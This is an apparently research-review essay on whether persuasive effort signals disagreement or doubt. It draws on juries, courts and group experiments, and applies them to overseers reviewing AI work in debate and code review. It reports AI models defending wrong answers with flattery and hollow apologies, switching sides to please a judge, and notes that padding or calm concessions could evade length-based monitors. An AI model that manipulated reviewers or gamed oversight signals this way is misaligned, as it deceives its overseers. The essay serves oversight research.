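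Schachter expected talk directed at the dissenter to rise and then fall, as members stopped thinking of the dissenter as someone whose agreement they needed. This happened only in the case-study clubs, whose members were interested in the club and had a relevant task. The radio clubs, which had neither, talked to the dissenter second most, though Schachter had expected them to do so least. When Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, groups again rejected the dissenter, though less strongly. The original pattern of communication appeared only as a trend in the replication, so it is not a solid basis for setting a threshold.

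The experiment also shows why effort can be a poor guide to whether a judgment is contested. The dissenter was playing a part, and most of the real participants favoured the same policy, so they would mostly have given the same answer if they had decided separately. The group's effort showed that one person was holding out, and it would presumably have been much the same however strong the case for counselling was.

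A fall in effort is ambiguous too. Members stopped trying to persuade the slider because the slider now agreed with them, but in the case-study clubs they also cut back on talking to a dissenter who still disagreed. According to *Conformity and Deviance*, later studies found that groups under time pressure first try to change the dissenter's mind, then ask the dissenter to go along so that they can finish, and eventually may act as if the dissenter were not there. An overseer watching only the number of messages could mistake this exclusion for agreement. The content of the messages would be more revealing, since it would show whether members were arguing about Johnny Rocco or asking the dissenter to let everyone go home.

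Thameling and Andrews (1992), in *Majority Responses to Opinion Deviates*, found that majorities generally answered a dissenter in cooperative, emotional and opinionated language, but these qualities varied with the dissenter's gender and use of evidence and qualifying expressions. If reviewers on a panel respond differently to women and men who raise the same objection, a measure of rhetorical intensity will reflect that difference as well as any disagreement. The dissenters in this study had little influence whatever they did, and Thameling and Andrews suggest the topic may have been the reason.

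Members with extreme views also have a recognisable style. Van Swol, Prahl and colleagues (2016), in *The Language of Extremity*, used software to analyse group discussions about whether the words "under God" belong in the US Pledge of Allegiance. Extreme members were more confident, thought they knew more, and used the word "you" more often than others. Using "you" reduced their influence. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, extreme members did not use simpler language than the rest, but groups with at least one extreme member had much less complex discussions overall. A detector that treated long, elaborate arguments as a sign of a divided group could therefore miss some of these groups. Frequent use of "you" might be a better clue, although it would suggest that a member has a strong opinion, not necessarily that the question is hard.

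### Courts and juries

Courts keep unusually good records of disagreement and effort. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) counted the words in 446 US Supreme Court majority opinions from 1963, 1980 and 1990. Signed opinions in cases with oral argument averaged 4,308 words when nobody dissented, 5,041 with one dissenting opinion and 6,177 with two or more. They attribute the difference to the justice writing for the majority revising the opinion to answer the dissent, the kind of response argumentation theory predicts.

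Important cases might attract both long opinions and dissents, so Epstein and colleagues controlled for subject, year and importance, which they estimated from how often later decisions cited the opinion. With these controls, majority opinions were still about 1,360 words longer when there were two or more dissenting opinions. With a single dissenting opinion, they were about 1,000 words longer if the majority mentioned the dissent, but only 277 words longer if it did not, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Concurring opinions, in which a judge supports the result but often disputes the reasoning, made no detectable difference to length. Majorities seem to write more when they answer an objection, and disagreements they ignore may have little effect on length.

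The link is also clear in the federal courts of appeals, where panels normally have three judges. Across 1,025 published decisions, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words with a dissent and 3,354 without one. After controls, a dissent added about 1,380 words to the majority opinion, roughly twice as many as a decision to reverse the lower court did.

A clear average difference in length can still be a weak sign of disagreement in an individual case. All the factors in the appeals-court analysis together explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in length. Only 8 per cent of the decisions had a dissent, so most of the unusually long opinions probably came from unanimous panels. Factors other than dissent also affected length. Supreme Court opinions from 1980 were about 2,000 words longer than comparable ones from 1963, a bigger difference than a single dissent made there. In the appeals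 courts, judges with heavier workloads wrote shorter opinions. Opinions were about 470 words shorter at the average caseload of 130 cases per judge than at the lightest caseload of 67.

Evidence from juries is similar, but it concerns deliberation time instead of word count. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (Burghardt, Rand and Girvan, 2017) analysed civil trials in Oregon and California, where a verdict needed the support of three quarters of the jurors. On average, juries deliberated for the shortest time when their final vote was unanimous. They took longest when about 30 or 60 per cent of jurors sided with the plaintiff, which is in or near the range where a jury cannot reach a verdict.

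These figures use the final vote, so they do not show how divided the jurors were at the start. A jury that began evenly split and argued its way to unanimity would count as unanimous. The link between initial disagreement and deliberation time could therefore be stronger or weaker than the one Burghardt and colleagues found. Under their best-fitting model of the deliberations, time could also contribute to division, because jurors tend to adopt the majority's opinion but become more stubborn the longer they have held their own.

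Burghardt and colleagues found that deliberation time also grew with roughly the square root of the trial's length, so a trial four times as long had deliberations about twice as long. Trial length was only weakly related to the final vote. *Factors Affecting the Length of Time a Jury Deliberates* (Brunell, Dave and Morgan, 2009) found that deliberation time in actual criminal and civil trials depended on the complexity of the case, how the court selected jurors, and whether the verdict was unanimous.

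The rule for reaching a decision may matter most. In the mock trials reported in the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for substantially longer than juries that needed only a simple majority. Jury size, 12 or 15, made no significant difference. Under a majority rule, eight of 15 jurors can stop arguing as soon as they know they agree, while under a unanimity rule they have to keep going until the last juror gives in. Two juries with the same initial split could therefore show very different amounts of persuasive effort.

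### Disagreement that leaves little trace

Evidence from juries suggests that disagreement often doesn't lead to argument, so an overseer who took a short, calm deliberation as a sign of agreement would often be mistaken. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans used questionnaires from jurors in 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Jurors reported what verdict they would have given if the decision had been theirs alone. Depending on how Waters and Hans measured the jury's verdict, 38 to 54 per cent of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently.

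By the lowest estimate, there were 351 dissenters. Of these, 82 held out until the jury failed to reach a verdict, and the other 269 (77 per cent) went along with the rest of the jury. Some of the 269 may have thought the question was about their view before the discussion. If so, the other jurors had persuaded them, and the true number of silent dissenters is lower.

The same jurors' reports also give some support for the link between disagreement and effort. Juries with a dissenter reported more conflict and more time spent convincing one another, and dissenting jurors said they had participated more than others, even though they felt less influential. So these disagreements were often voiced at some point. But the dissenters who conformed were also more likely than other jurors to say they had too little time to express their views. They had also been less certain of their votes, but doubt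 that leads a person to give way is different from private doubt that leads a person to advocate.

*Conformity and Deviance* also describes Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants had to say which of several lines matched another in length after a group of actors had unanimously given a plainly wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. In interviews afterwards, some who had conformed said the group had made them doubt their own eyes, while others said they had known the right answer and gone along anyway. When a single ally always answered correctly, conformity fell from 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent, so whether participants voiced disagreement depended heavily on whether anyone else had.

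Judges have life tenure and are used to arguing, but they stay quiet too. Epstein and colleagues call this dissent aversion. Dissents make extra work for colleagues and can irritate them, so a judge may disagree with an opinion and join it anyway. They describe the effect with a simple model. If each of n judges independently favours the appellant with probability p, and a judge who disagrees with the majority is willing to say so with probability d, the chance of at least one dissent is

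d·[1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ].

For a given panel, dissents are most common when p is 50 per cent, meaning the case is closely balanced. But differences in d between panels can easily hide this pattern. If three judges always speak up when they disagree, a case in which each has a 90 per cent chance of favouring the appellant produces a dissent 27 per cent of the time. If they speak up only a quarter of the time, a perfectly balanced case produces one 19 per cent of the time. Someone comparing the two panels by their dissents would wrongly conclude that the first had the more difficult cases.

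The difference between real courts is even larger. About 60 per cent of Supreme Court cases have a dissent, compared with about 8 per cent of published appeals-court decisions. Epstein and colleagues calculate that having nine judges instead of three only roughly doubles the chance of a dissent. They take much of the remaining gap as evidence that appeals judges are more reluctant to dissent, although the Supreme Court also hears harder cases. In appeals courts with heavier caseloads, dissents are less common and opinions are shorter, so being busy seems to reduce both recorded dissent and the effort that might have revealed disagreement.

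People who do signal disagreement often do it indirectly. *Online Social Regulation* (Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes, 2020) cites earlier research finding that people talking face to face seldom take an explicit stance against one another. They frown, pause for a moment, or say "maybe" and "I do not know for sure". In the paper's own experiment, 32 groups of three Dutch students discussed controversial topics both face to face and in an online chat. A fourth member, working with the researchers, voiced a right-wing opinion among the mostly left-wing students.

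The students' reactions were less ambiguous online, and they gave one another less immediate feedback. They felt that others were ignoring them or behaving with less restraint, and they saw their groups as more polarised. Roos and colleagues suggest that text makes it harder to soften a disagreement, and that people blamed one another for effects of the medium. In their view, being online may not have made anyone more hostile. A program that scored transcripts for rhetorical intensity could make the same error, rating a panel that met in a chat channel as more divided than one that met in a room. It would have even less evidence to use if the transcript of the in-person meeting left out frowns and pauses.

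In all these cases, somebody knows that they disagree. A group can also reach a sincere consensus that would not survive if its members knew more. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) explores this with a computer simulation of two subgroups with opposed interests. Option A is best for one subgroup, option B is best for the other, and option C is second best for both. No member starts with all the arguments. Members share arguments one at a time and update their view of what is best for them, and the discussion ends as soon as everyone prefers the same option. They would disagree if they were fully informed, so they can reach consensus only if some of them are wrong about what is best for them.

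Stein and colleagues compare two styles of argument. Advocates always argue for the option they currently prefer. Diplomats do the same unless the listener seems to like that option least, in which case they argue for their own second choice. When group members start with an accurate idea of what suits them, diplomats are more likely than advocates to reach an ill-informed consensus. When their initial ideas are inaccurate, advocates tend to converge while diplomats end up disagreeing. So neither forceful nor polite argument is a reliable sign that a consensus is sound.

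The simulation models conflicting interests and is not meant to describe any real group. But reviewers of AI output often have different responsibilities. Suppose a security engineer and a product manager both want to approve the payments change from the code-review example because neither knows about the problem with simultaneous payments. If they knew, the engineer might want to delay the release while the manager accepted the risk. Until someone raised the problem, they would have nothing to argue about, so a flag based on persuasive effort would not be triggered.

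### Persuasion that looks mild

Forceful argument may also be a poor sign that someone is changing minds. Freeborn and colleagues studied this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Posters award a badge called a delta to replies that change their minds. The dataset has 3,051 original posts and about 293,000 comments. The researchers had a language model label replies for ten rhetorical strategies, then estimated how each strategy was related to winning a delta.

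Replies that conceded a point or offered a compromise were more likely to succeed, with a coefficient of +0.86 (zero would mean no relationship). Showing empathy also helped (+0.39). The coefficients were negative for changing the subject (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions and arguments (−0.37), and even, slightly, for using logic and evidence (−0.16). Emotional appeals made no detectable difference.

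These figures do not show that conceding a point causes people to change their minds. A writer may concede more readily to a poster who already seems open to persuasion. A model produced most of the labels, with limited human checking. Freeborn and colleagues warn that the logic category may include replies that only mention evidence without using it well. People also come to the forum willing to be persuaded, which is not true of every reviewer.

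Even so, the results cast doubt on any simple measure of intensity. In the code-review example, the AI could answer the objection about simultaneous payments by writing, "You're right that the tests don't cover this, and I should have said so. I still think the risk is small." This reply is shorter and calmer than a message with six pieces of evidence. Judging by the ChangeMyView results, it might also be more persuasive, whether or not the risk was actually small. A flag that reacted to escalation would catch the long message but miss this one.

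### Reading effort on a panel of reviewers

A panel that reviews an AI's work can detect disagreement more simply by voting privately before its members talk, though three votes are a crude measure. If p is 50 per cent and every vote is recorded, Epstein and colleagues' formula gives a three-person panel a 75 per cent chance of splitting, so a quarter of perfectly balanced questions would still get a unanimous vote.

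The reviewers' persuasive effort probably wouldn't reveal many of these missed cases. If all three happen to agree, none has a colleague to persuade, so their discussion will probably be short. Adding reviewers would help much more. With nine voting independently, a balanced question would get a unanimous vote only about once in 250 times.

Persuasive effort is a more useful signal once the reviewers are talking, particularly if nobody has recorded their votes. If they address more and more of their messages to one member, as in most of Schachter's clubs, that member probably still disagrees, and it would be worth finding out why before the panel decides. If the messages then stop, the panel could use Waters and Hans's question and privately ask each reviewer what they would have decided alone. This would help to distinguish a reviewer who has changed their mind from one who has given up,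 and would take about a minute per decision.

Any threshold for high effort would have to be specific to the panel and account for the size of the task. Reviewers who must be unanimous will probably talk longer than reviewers who need a majority, and reviewers with a long queue will say less about each item. If reviewers behaved like the jurors in Burghardt and colleagues' data, they would discuss a change that took four hours to examine about twice as much as one that took an hour, even if they disagreed no more about it.

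Low persuasive effort is not evidence that a review went well. *Conformity and Deviance* reports a 1987 study by Wall, Galanes and Love in which 24 student groups chose and ranked workshop topics for new students. The groups with no conflict did the worst work but were the most satisfied with the experience. Groups whose conflicts were mostly constructive did the best work, and they had more conflict than groups that quarrelled destructively. If reviewers learned that a lively argument would get their decision delayed for further checking, they might argue less, and the panel could lose some of the disagreement that makes it useful.

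US federal courts already have something similar to a flag, but it responds to recorded disagreement instead of effort. Epstein and colleagues estimate that between 1986 and 1993 the Supreme Court agreed to hear about 9.0 per cent of appeals-court cases with a dissent and 1.7 per cent of those without one. Some of that difference may be because dissents are more common in important cases. A dissent shows the higher court which judge disagreed and why, whereas a long majority opinion alone would leave the court to guess whether anyone had disagreed.

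## Persuasive effort and the speaker's own doubt

Someone who argues hard may be facing disagreement or may be privately unsure. In the code-review example, the reviewer's objection is already on the record, but the AI's confidence that the change is safe is not. If doubt made speakers argue harder, a longer reply from the AI would be some evidence that it was unsure.

### People whose confidence has been shaken

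The best-known evidence is still Gal and Rucker's three experiments in *When in Doubt, Shout!*, which shook people's confidence in two different ways.

In the first experiment, 88 students wrote down their views on testing consumer goods on animals. Half of them had to use their non-dominant hand, because earlier studies had found that people have less confidence in what they write that way. Everyone then wrote a message to persuade another person. The students who had started with their non-dominant hand reported less confidence in their views and wrote significantly longer messages. According to Christianity Today (2011), all the students wrote the persuasive message with their dominant hand, so clumsy handwriting cannot explain the difference in length.

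In the second experiment, some of the 151 participants recalled times when they had felt certain, and others recalled times when they had felt doubtful. They then imagined convincing someone to share their diet, whether vegan, vegetarian or meat-eating. Those who had recalled doubt wrote longer messages and spent more time on them, but only if their diet was important to them.

Gal and Rucker's third experiment used the same memory task with 106 students who preferred Macs to PCs. Half imagined persuading a committed Windows user, and half imagined persuading an open-minded one. Doubt increased their effort only when the other person seemed open to persuasion.

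The effect also disappeared in the first experiment if students began by listing their own favourite things, such as books, cities and songs. Listing their parents' favourites did not remove it. According to Truthout's *Shouts Banish Doubts*, Gal and Rucker's explanation is that advocating a belief helps people get rid of uncomfortable doubt. Someone who has just been reminded of who they are presumably needs this less. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an AI model.

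The experiments were small. If the 88 students were spread evenly across the four combinations of writing hand and list, each group had about 22 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.86 standard deviations or larger, which is large for psychology. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overstate it. No direct replication appears to have been published, so the true effect may be much smaller.

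If the true difference were 0.86 standard deviations and message lengths followed a bell curve, a doubtful writer's message would be longer than a confident writer's about 73 per cent of the time. An overseer who took the longer message to be the doubtful writer's would therefore be wrong in more than a quarter of comparisons. In practice, the overseer would usually have only one message and would not know how much that person normally writes.

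The source of the doubt also limits what an overseer could conclude. Writing with the non-dominant hand or recalling an unrelated moment of uncertainty gives a person no information about animal testing or diet. Both groups had the same evidence, and competent judges were equally likely to disagree about it. Even if the effect is real, extra effort would be a sign that the speaker feels unsure, which might have nothing to do with how contested the judgment is.

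The participants wrote to strangers, as Scientific American's *Drowning Out Doubt* notes, and did not have to deal with a reply, so the experiments provide little evidence about escalation. They do suggest that the audience matters. A doubtful person might put extra effort into convincing a judge, who is supposed to be open to persuasion, but none into convincing a debate opponent, who is not.

### The prophecy behind the theory

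The idea that doubt produces advocacy is much older than these experiments. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, describes a small group led by Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a flood would destroy the world and flying saucers would rescue her followers. In their account, the group avoided publicity before the predicted date, but when neither the flood nor the saucers came, its members decided their devotion had saved the Earth and began seeking converts.

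Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that conflict. The followers had given up too much to abandon the belief easily, but they could reduce the discomfort by persuading others, since a belief feels more secure when more people share it. Gal and Rucker point out in *When in Doubt, Shout!* that nobody had tested this prediction experimentally, and that the original case could be interpreted in several ways.

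The case is now disputed. In 2025, Thomas Kelly used newly opened archival material to argue, in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, that the group had looked for converts well before the predicted date, and that its members gave up both the belief and the recruiting soon after the prophecy failed. Kelly also argues that the researchers, who had joined the group under cover, influenced the events they were describing.

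Gal and Rucker's results do not depend on whether Festinger was right about Martin's followers. But if Kelly is correct, the people in the most famous real-life example of doubt turning into advocacy actually lost their belief and fell silent. Doubt could lead to either response, since a person whose confidence is only shaken still has a belief to defend. Among the jurors Waters and Hans surveyed, those who went along with a verdict they disagreed with had been less certain than others. An overseer who expected doubtful speakers to argue forcefully would miss people like them.

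### Wordy answers from uncertain models

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* reported a similar link in AI models in 2024. The researchers asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. They told the models to be as concise as possible and counted any answer longer than three tokens (words or pieces of words) as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose answers to between 15 and 50 per cent of the questions, depending on the dataset.

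Verbose answers were usually worse. On questions about research papers, concise answers contained an average of 63 per cent of the words in the correct answer, while verbose ones contained 42 per cent. On the other four datasets, the average gap was about 9 to 13 percentage points. There were exceptions, including one dataset on which Claude 3 Haiku did better when it was verbose.

The researchers measured uncertainty separately in four of the models. For three, they calculated how unpredictable the model's words were from its own probabilities, and for the fourth they checked how much its answers varied when they repeated the question. By these measures, all four were more uncertain when they wrote more.

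The researchers suggest that uncertainty can make answers longer because a model writes one token at a time. When the model is sure, the token that begins the answer is clearly the most probable. When it is unsure, no informative token stands out, so it may choose a safe one, such as the start of the question repeated back, and then has to keep going to finish the sentence. Some verbose answers were also vague or listed several possibilities. One model answered "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items. Another answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, though the correct answer was bunny costumes.

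This is very different from arguing with a reviewer. The wordy answers look more like stalling than persuasion, and the models are now old. Still, the finding shows that the length of a model's answers can depend on its uncertainty without the motive Gal and Rucker propose for people, a wish to reassure themselves.

### Long reasoning as a sign of error

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user cannot see it. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace and have studied whether its length predicts mistakes.

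Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering trivia, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level knowledge, and reasoning in many subjects. With the models' results combined, the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for a right one, depending on the benchmark. Combining the results may have affected these ratios, because some models write longer traces than others whatever the question.

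A better guide is how well trace length separates right from wrong answers within one model. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the longer trace 68.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected if length were unrelated to correctness. The figure was similar for each of the three models. Trace lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that Braun and colleagues consider length useful in aggregate but insufficient for judging a single answer.

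Length did much better in one part of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, it ranked 84 to 93 per cent of pairs correctly for eight models or model settings. It did worse in every case on the other four benchmarks, by 8 to 22 percentage points. Althoubi had used MATH-500 to develop the study's measures, so the drop suggests that a length threshold chosen on familiar questions may fail on new ones.

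The format of the questions probably explains part of the drop. Length ranked 76 to 97 per cent of pairs correctly across the three mathematics benchmarks with open-ended answers, but only 52 to 80 per cent across the two multiple-choice ones. A model that guesses the right option has no more reason to be confident than one that guesses wrongly, so no measure taken from its own output can reliably tell the two cases apart.

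Counting words that sound uncertain adds little to measuring a text's length. For one model, the number of expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" ranked 81 per cent of pairs on MATH-500 correctly. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the figure fell to 47 per cent, slightly worse than chance. Longer texts have room for more of these words. The same is true of emphatic words, so anyone who counts them to measure rhetorical intensity would need to check that the count is not just measuring length.

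Long traces also mean different things for different models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 450 answers to MATH-500 problems from each of four models and sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each group.

| Model | Best group | Longest group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% |
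| R1-Distill-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 84.4% |

Each group has only 45 answers, so the exact figures are noisy, but the difference between the models is large. An overseer who checked the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's answers would find 25 wrong answers out of 45, roughly a quarter of all its errors. For Qwen3, the overseer would find 7, less than a tenth of its errors, so checking a random tenth would work better.

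Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models do in their longest traces. They cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. On average, a model could skip the last 61 to 93 per cent of the steps in a correct trace and still give the right answer. For QwQ and Qwen3, the first step alone was enough in more than half of the correct traces. These two models seem to check and restate their work routinely, whereas an unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 more often means that the problem is difficult for it.

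Habits like these are unsurprising if training rewards only correct answers. Zhai and colleagues prove, in a simple model, that when extra steps carry no penalty and might help, no policy that stops after a finite number of steps on average is optimal. In practice, length limits force a language model to stop. Harder problems still take more steps. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps to reach the right answer on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 19 on the hardest.

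### Work on a problem and words for a judge

These results come from reasoning traces, so they don't establish that an AI that argues at length is probably wrong. A model solving an equation keeps writing because it has not found an answer or is checking one, and it can, and often should, revise its answer along the way. A debater already has an answer and keeps writing because the judge may not accept it.

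An AI that reasons more about a question does not necessarily post more about it. In the code-review example, the AI might write 10,000 words of reasoning about whether two payments could overwrite each other, then post two sentences saying that they cannot. It might also do no work and post a page of reassurance. An overseer who used only the posted messages to judge when the AI found the question harder would rank the two replies in the wrong order.

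Some of the evidence from reasoning traces should still apply to arguments. The differences between models are another reason to compare the length of a speaker's messages with that speaker's usual length. Reasoning traces have a fairly direct connection to difficulty, yet even they separate right from wrong unevenly, so an overseer has little reason to expect more from messages written to persuade. An overseer should also test a threshold from one type of question before using it on another.

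The claim that longer text indicates error does not carry over to oversight deliberations. Length also does not indicate a contested judgment, even in reasoning traces. Competent judges with enough time would agree on the answer to a competition mathematics problem, so a long trace on one shows that the problem was hard for that model. Conversely, a model could decide in one step whether a risk is acceptable, even if experts would divide evenly on the question.

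Braun and colleagues also show that a model's reasoning can easily get longer without the model becoming less certain. They gave Gemma 4 simple questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled its reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on), which lengthened the trace without making the question harder. They kept only cases in which its answer stayed the same. A debater that pads its messages for the judge would have the same effect, but with padding that looks more plausible than counting.

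An overseer has more direct ways to detect doubt. Braun and colleagues' own method measures patterns inside the model associated with words for doubt and certainty, and combines them with how unpredictable the model's reasoning is. It ranked 71 per cent of pairs correctly. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, its accuracy was 69 per cent, while the accuracy of ranking by length fell to 52 per cent. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an outside overseer may not have.

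Asking the same question several times requires no such access. For the Qwen3 models in Althoubi's study, ranking by agreement among eight separate answers was correct for 92 to 96 per cent of pairs on MATH-500 and 81 to 89 per cent on the other benchmarks. This method can miss errors that a model repeats every time. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned first.

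### Arguing for and against one's own answer

A speaker may also argue for something it does not believe. Debate requires this of at least one side whenever the two systems would give the same answer if asked. Carro and colleagues studied such arguments in their 2025 experiment, using questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

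Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions and four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times, told it to take a clear position, and recorded its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded those where any model was inconsistent on the reworded version, which left 145. A "belief" here is a position that a model takes reliably, which they acknowledge is a fairly weak measure.

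The models then debated each question in pairs, with three turns each. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which position was right. In one format, the debaters wrote each turn at the same time and every model argued both positions. All four did better when defending the position they had taken beforehand. The same was true in consultancy, where they had no opponent.

Carro and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5, to compare the quality of the arguments. They showed it two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own position and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 more often chose the argument against the model's own position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These arguments also tended to attack the opponent slightly more.

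Both results can be true because the two judges had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku read a whole debate and decided which position was right. GPT-5 compared individual arguments on qualities such as clarity, and an argument can be clear and relevant while supporting a conclusion that the reader rejects.

The judge's own views probably explain much of the advantage in winning. When the same question came up in different debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same position about 85 per cent of the time, whoever was defending it. The models also seem to have shared many moral priorities, such as putting the law ahead of a promise. One question was whether a personal trainer should exaggerate their qualifications. If the debaters and the judge all start out thinking the trainer should not, whoever defends honesty will usually win, even with a mediocre argument. The result therefore doesn't show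 that believing something makes a model argue for it more convincingly.

The arguments might also have been better because the position was harder to defend. A debater with common sense on its side can state the obvious, while its opponent has to find examples and explain why the obvious answer is wrong. Carro and colleagues compare this to lying, which takes people mental effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, though they are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI. GPT-5's own moral views may also have influenced its ratings.

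An overseer cannot reliably judge from an argument's polish whether the AI believes it. The AI in the code-review example might write an unusually clear and well-supported defence of its change, yet not call the change safe if asked privately. But some positions are easy to defend well because they are right. Carro and colleagues could compare a model's best efforts on both sides of the same question, whereas a reviewer normally sees only one side.

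The side a model chooses to defend is not much better evidence of what it believes. Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character suggested a view opposite to the models' own, then let the models choose which side to defend. One such judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the position they expected the judge to prefer, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

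The experiment also provides limited evidence about doubt. Carro and colleagues discarded every question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which removed many of the questions on which the models were least settled. The experiment therefore compared models arguing for a position they held firmly with models arguing against one. An undecided model might argue differently from either.

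Their preliminary step could be more useful to an overseer than anything in the debates. Before the AI knows which side it will have to defend, the overseer could ask it privately whether the change is safe, repeat the question a few times and then reword it. A model may have learned to give the answer that people want, so a steady reply doesn't prove that the model believes it. But if the reply changes when the overseer writes "two customers pay at once" instead of "concurrent transactions", the AI has no settled view on whether the change is safe, however confidently it later argues that it is.

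## What AI systems and their overseers do when they disagree

Flagging persuasive effort as a sign of disagreement assumes that AI systems, like people, argue harder when someone disagrees with them, and there is evidence that they do. But it is also well documented that AI models tend to drop correct answers as soon as a user questions them, and a model that gives in immediately has no reason to argue. People who disagree with an AI may not argue much either.

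### The consultants who questioned GPT-4

The best-known evidence that AI systems escalate comes from a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues. According to Walsh, the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers chose a problem they expected to be beyond the model, logged every exchange (4,339 prompts in all), and studied what GPT-4 wrote when the consultants tried to check its work. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, say the consultants did this by checking facts, exposing flaws and pushing back.

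The researchers sorted GPT-4's tactics by Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. To defend its credibility, GPT-4 apologised for errors while treating them as minor. Once, it apologised for the confusion, then added that the consultant had not provided any financial data. Its appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures. Its appeals to emotion included telling consultants they were right and writing about what "we" should do.

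GPT-4 began with statistics, moved on to apologies and flattery, and ended by mixing all three kinds of appeal. A simple detector would probably catch only the first stage, when the replies were full of data and should have raised a count of words or facts. Apologies and flattery add few facts, and they sound milder than the certain or accusing language that a score for rhetorical intensity might measure. Detecting the last stage would require counting the kinds of appeal in each reply.

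The first stage may matter most, because AI persuaders seem to be best at supplying information quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, using 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when it was limited to human writing speed and message length.

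Published accounts give different sizes for the GPT-4 study. Walsh says there were 72 consultants, as do Ferrazzi and Smith. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, an article for Harvard Business Review, gives 244. Skills4Good AI's *is ai persuasion bombing you*, a newsletter from a company that sells training, repeats that figure and mentions 132 attempts at validation. Both figures could be right if 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it a total of 132 times. This would fit Walsh's summary, which describes the 72 as consultants who attempted to validate GPT-4's output. It would also fit the total of 4,339 prompts, which is about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, a lot for one business case. This is only a guess, as none of these accounts explains the difference.

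The newsletter also claims that GPT-4 escalated in all 132 cases. If so, escalation is a worse basis for a flag, because it would be evidence about a recommendation only if GPT-4 defended bad recommendations harder than good ones. The study does not compare these cases with ones in which the model was right.

It also covers only one task and one old model. Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, doubts that the business case had a correct answer, and remarks that a business student might defend their approach against an expert in the same way. If several brands were reasonable choices, some of the apparent stubbornness may have been an ordinary defence of one of them.

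### Apologies that concede nothing

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. They asked 14 models 210 questions, then challenged the answers with scripted objections such as "That's baseless." They used these objections regardless of whether an answer was right, and about 96 per cent of the answers to the factual questions were right. The other questions asked for explanations or advice, which are harder to mark. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14 models, also labelled the 32,340 replies.

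The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies and softened it in another 18 per cent. They accommodated the user in 85 per cent, for example by apologising or offering praise, and openly pushed back in only 2 per cent. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but in 59 per cent of those the model did not change its claim.

So apologising while holding firm is ordinary behaviour for AI models, even though it looked like a sales tactic in the GPT-4 study. It is probably common when they are right, though Alnasser and colleagues did not compare apologies for right and wrong answers. An overseer should not treat an apology as a sign that the model has reconsidered or is manipulating anyone.

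The tone of a reply also depended on the tone of the challenge. Models apologised in 22.5 per cent of replies to mild challenges, such as "I don't think that's quite right", and in 42.4 per cent of replies to strong ones, such as "That's completely false", even though the criticism was the same. A detector that scored the model's emotional language would therefore partly measure how blunt the user was.

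Models differed greatly in how they backed up a claim. On average, they cited a named source in 12 per cent of replies, but Grok 4.1 did so in about 62 per cent. If an overseer treated citations as a sign of effort, Grok would seem to be arguing hard in most of its conversations. Each conversation contained only one challenge, so the experiment cannot show whether newer models go through the same later stages as GPT-4.

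### Confidence that rises on both sides

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* found that models grew more confident of winning as they debated, even though each had to listen to an opponent. The study used ten models and six policy topics, and each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. In 60 debates between different models, the average rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speech to 83.3 per cent after the last.

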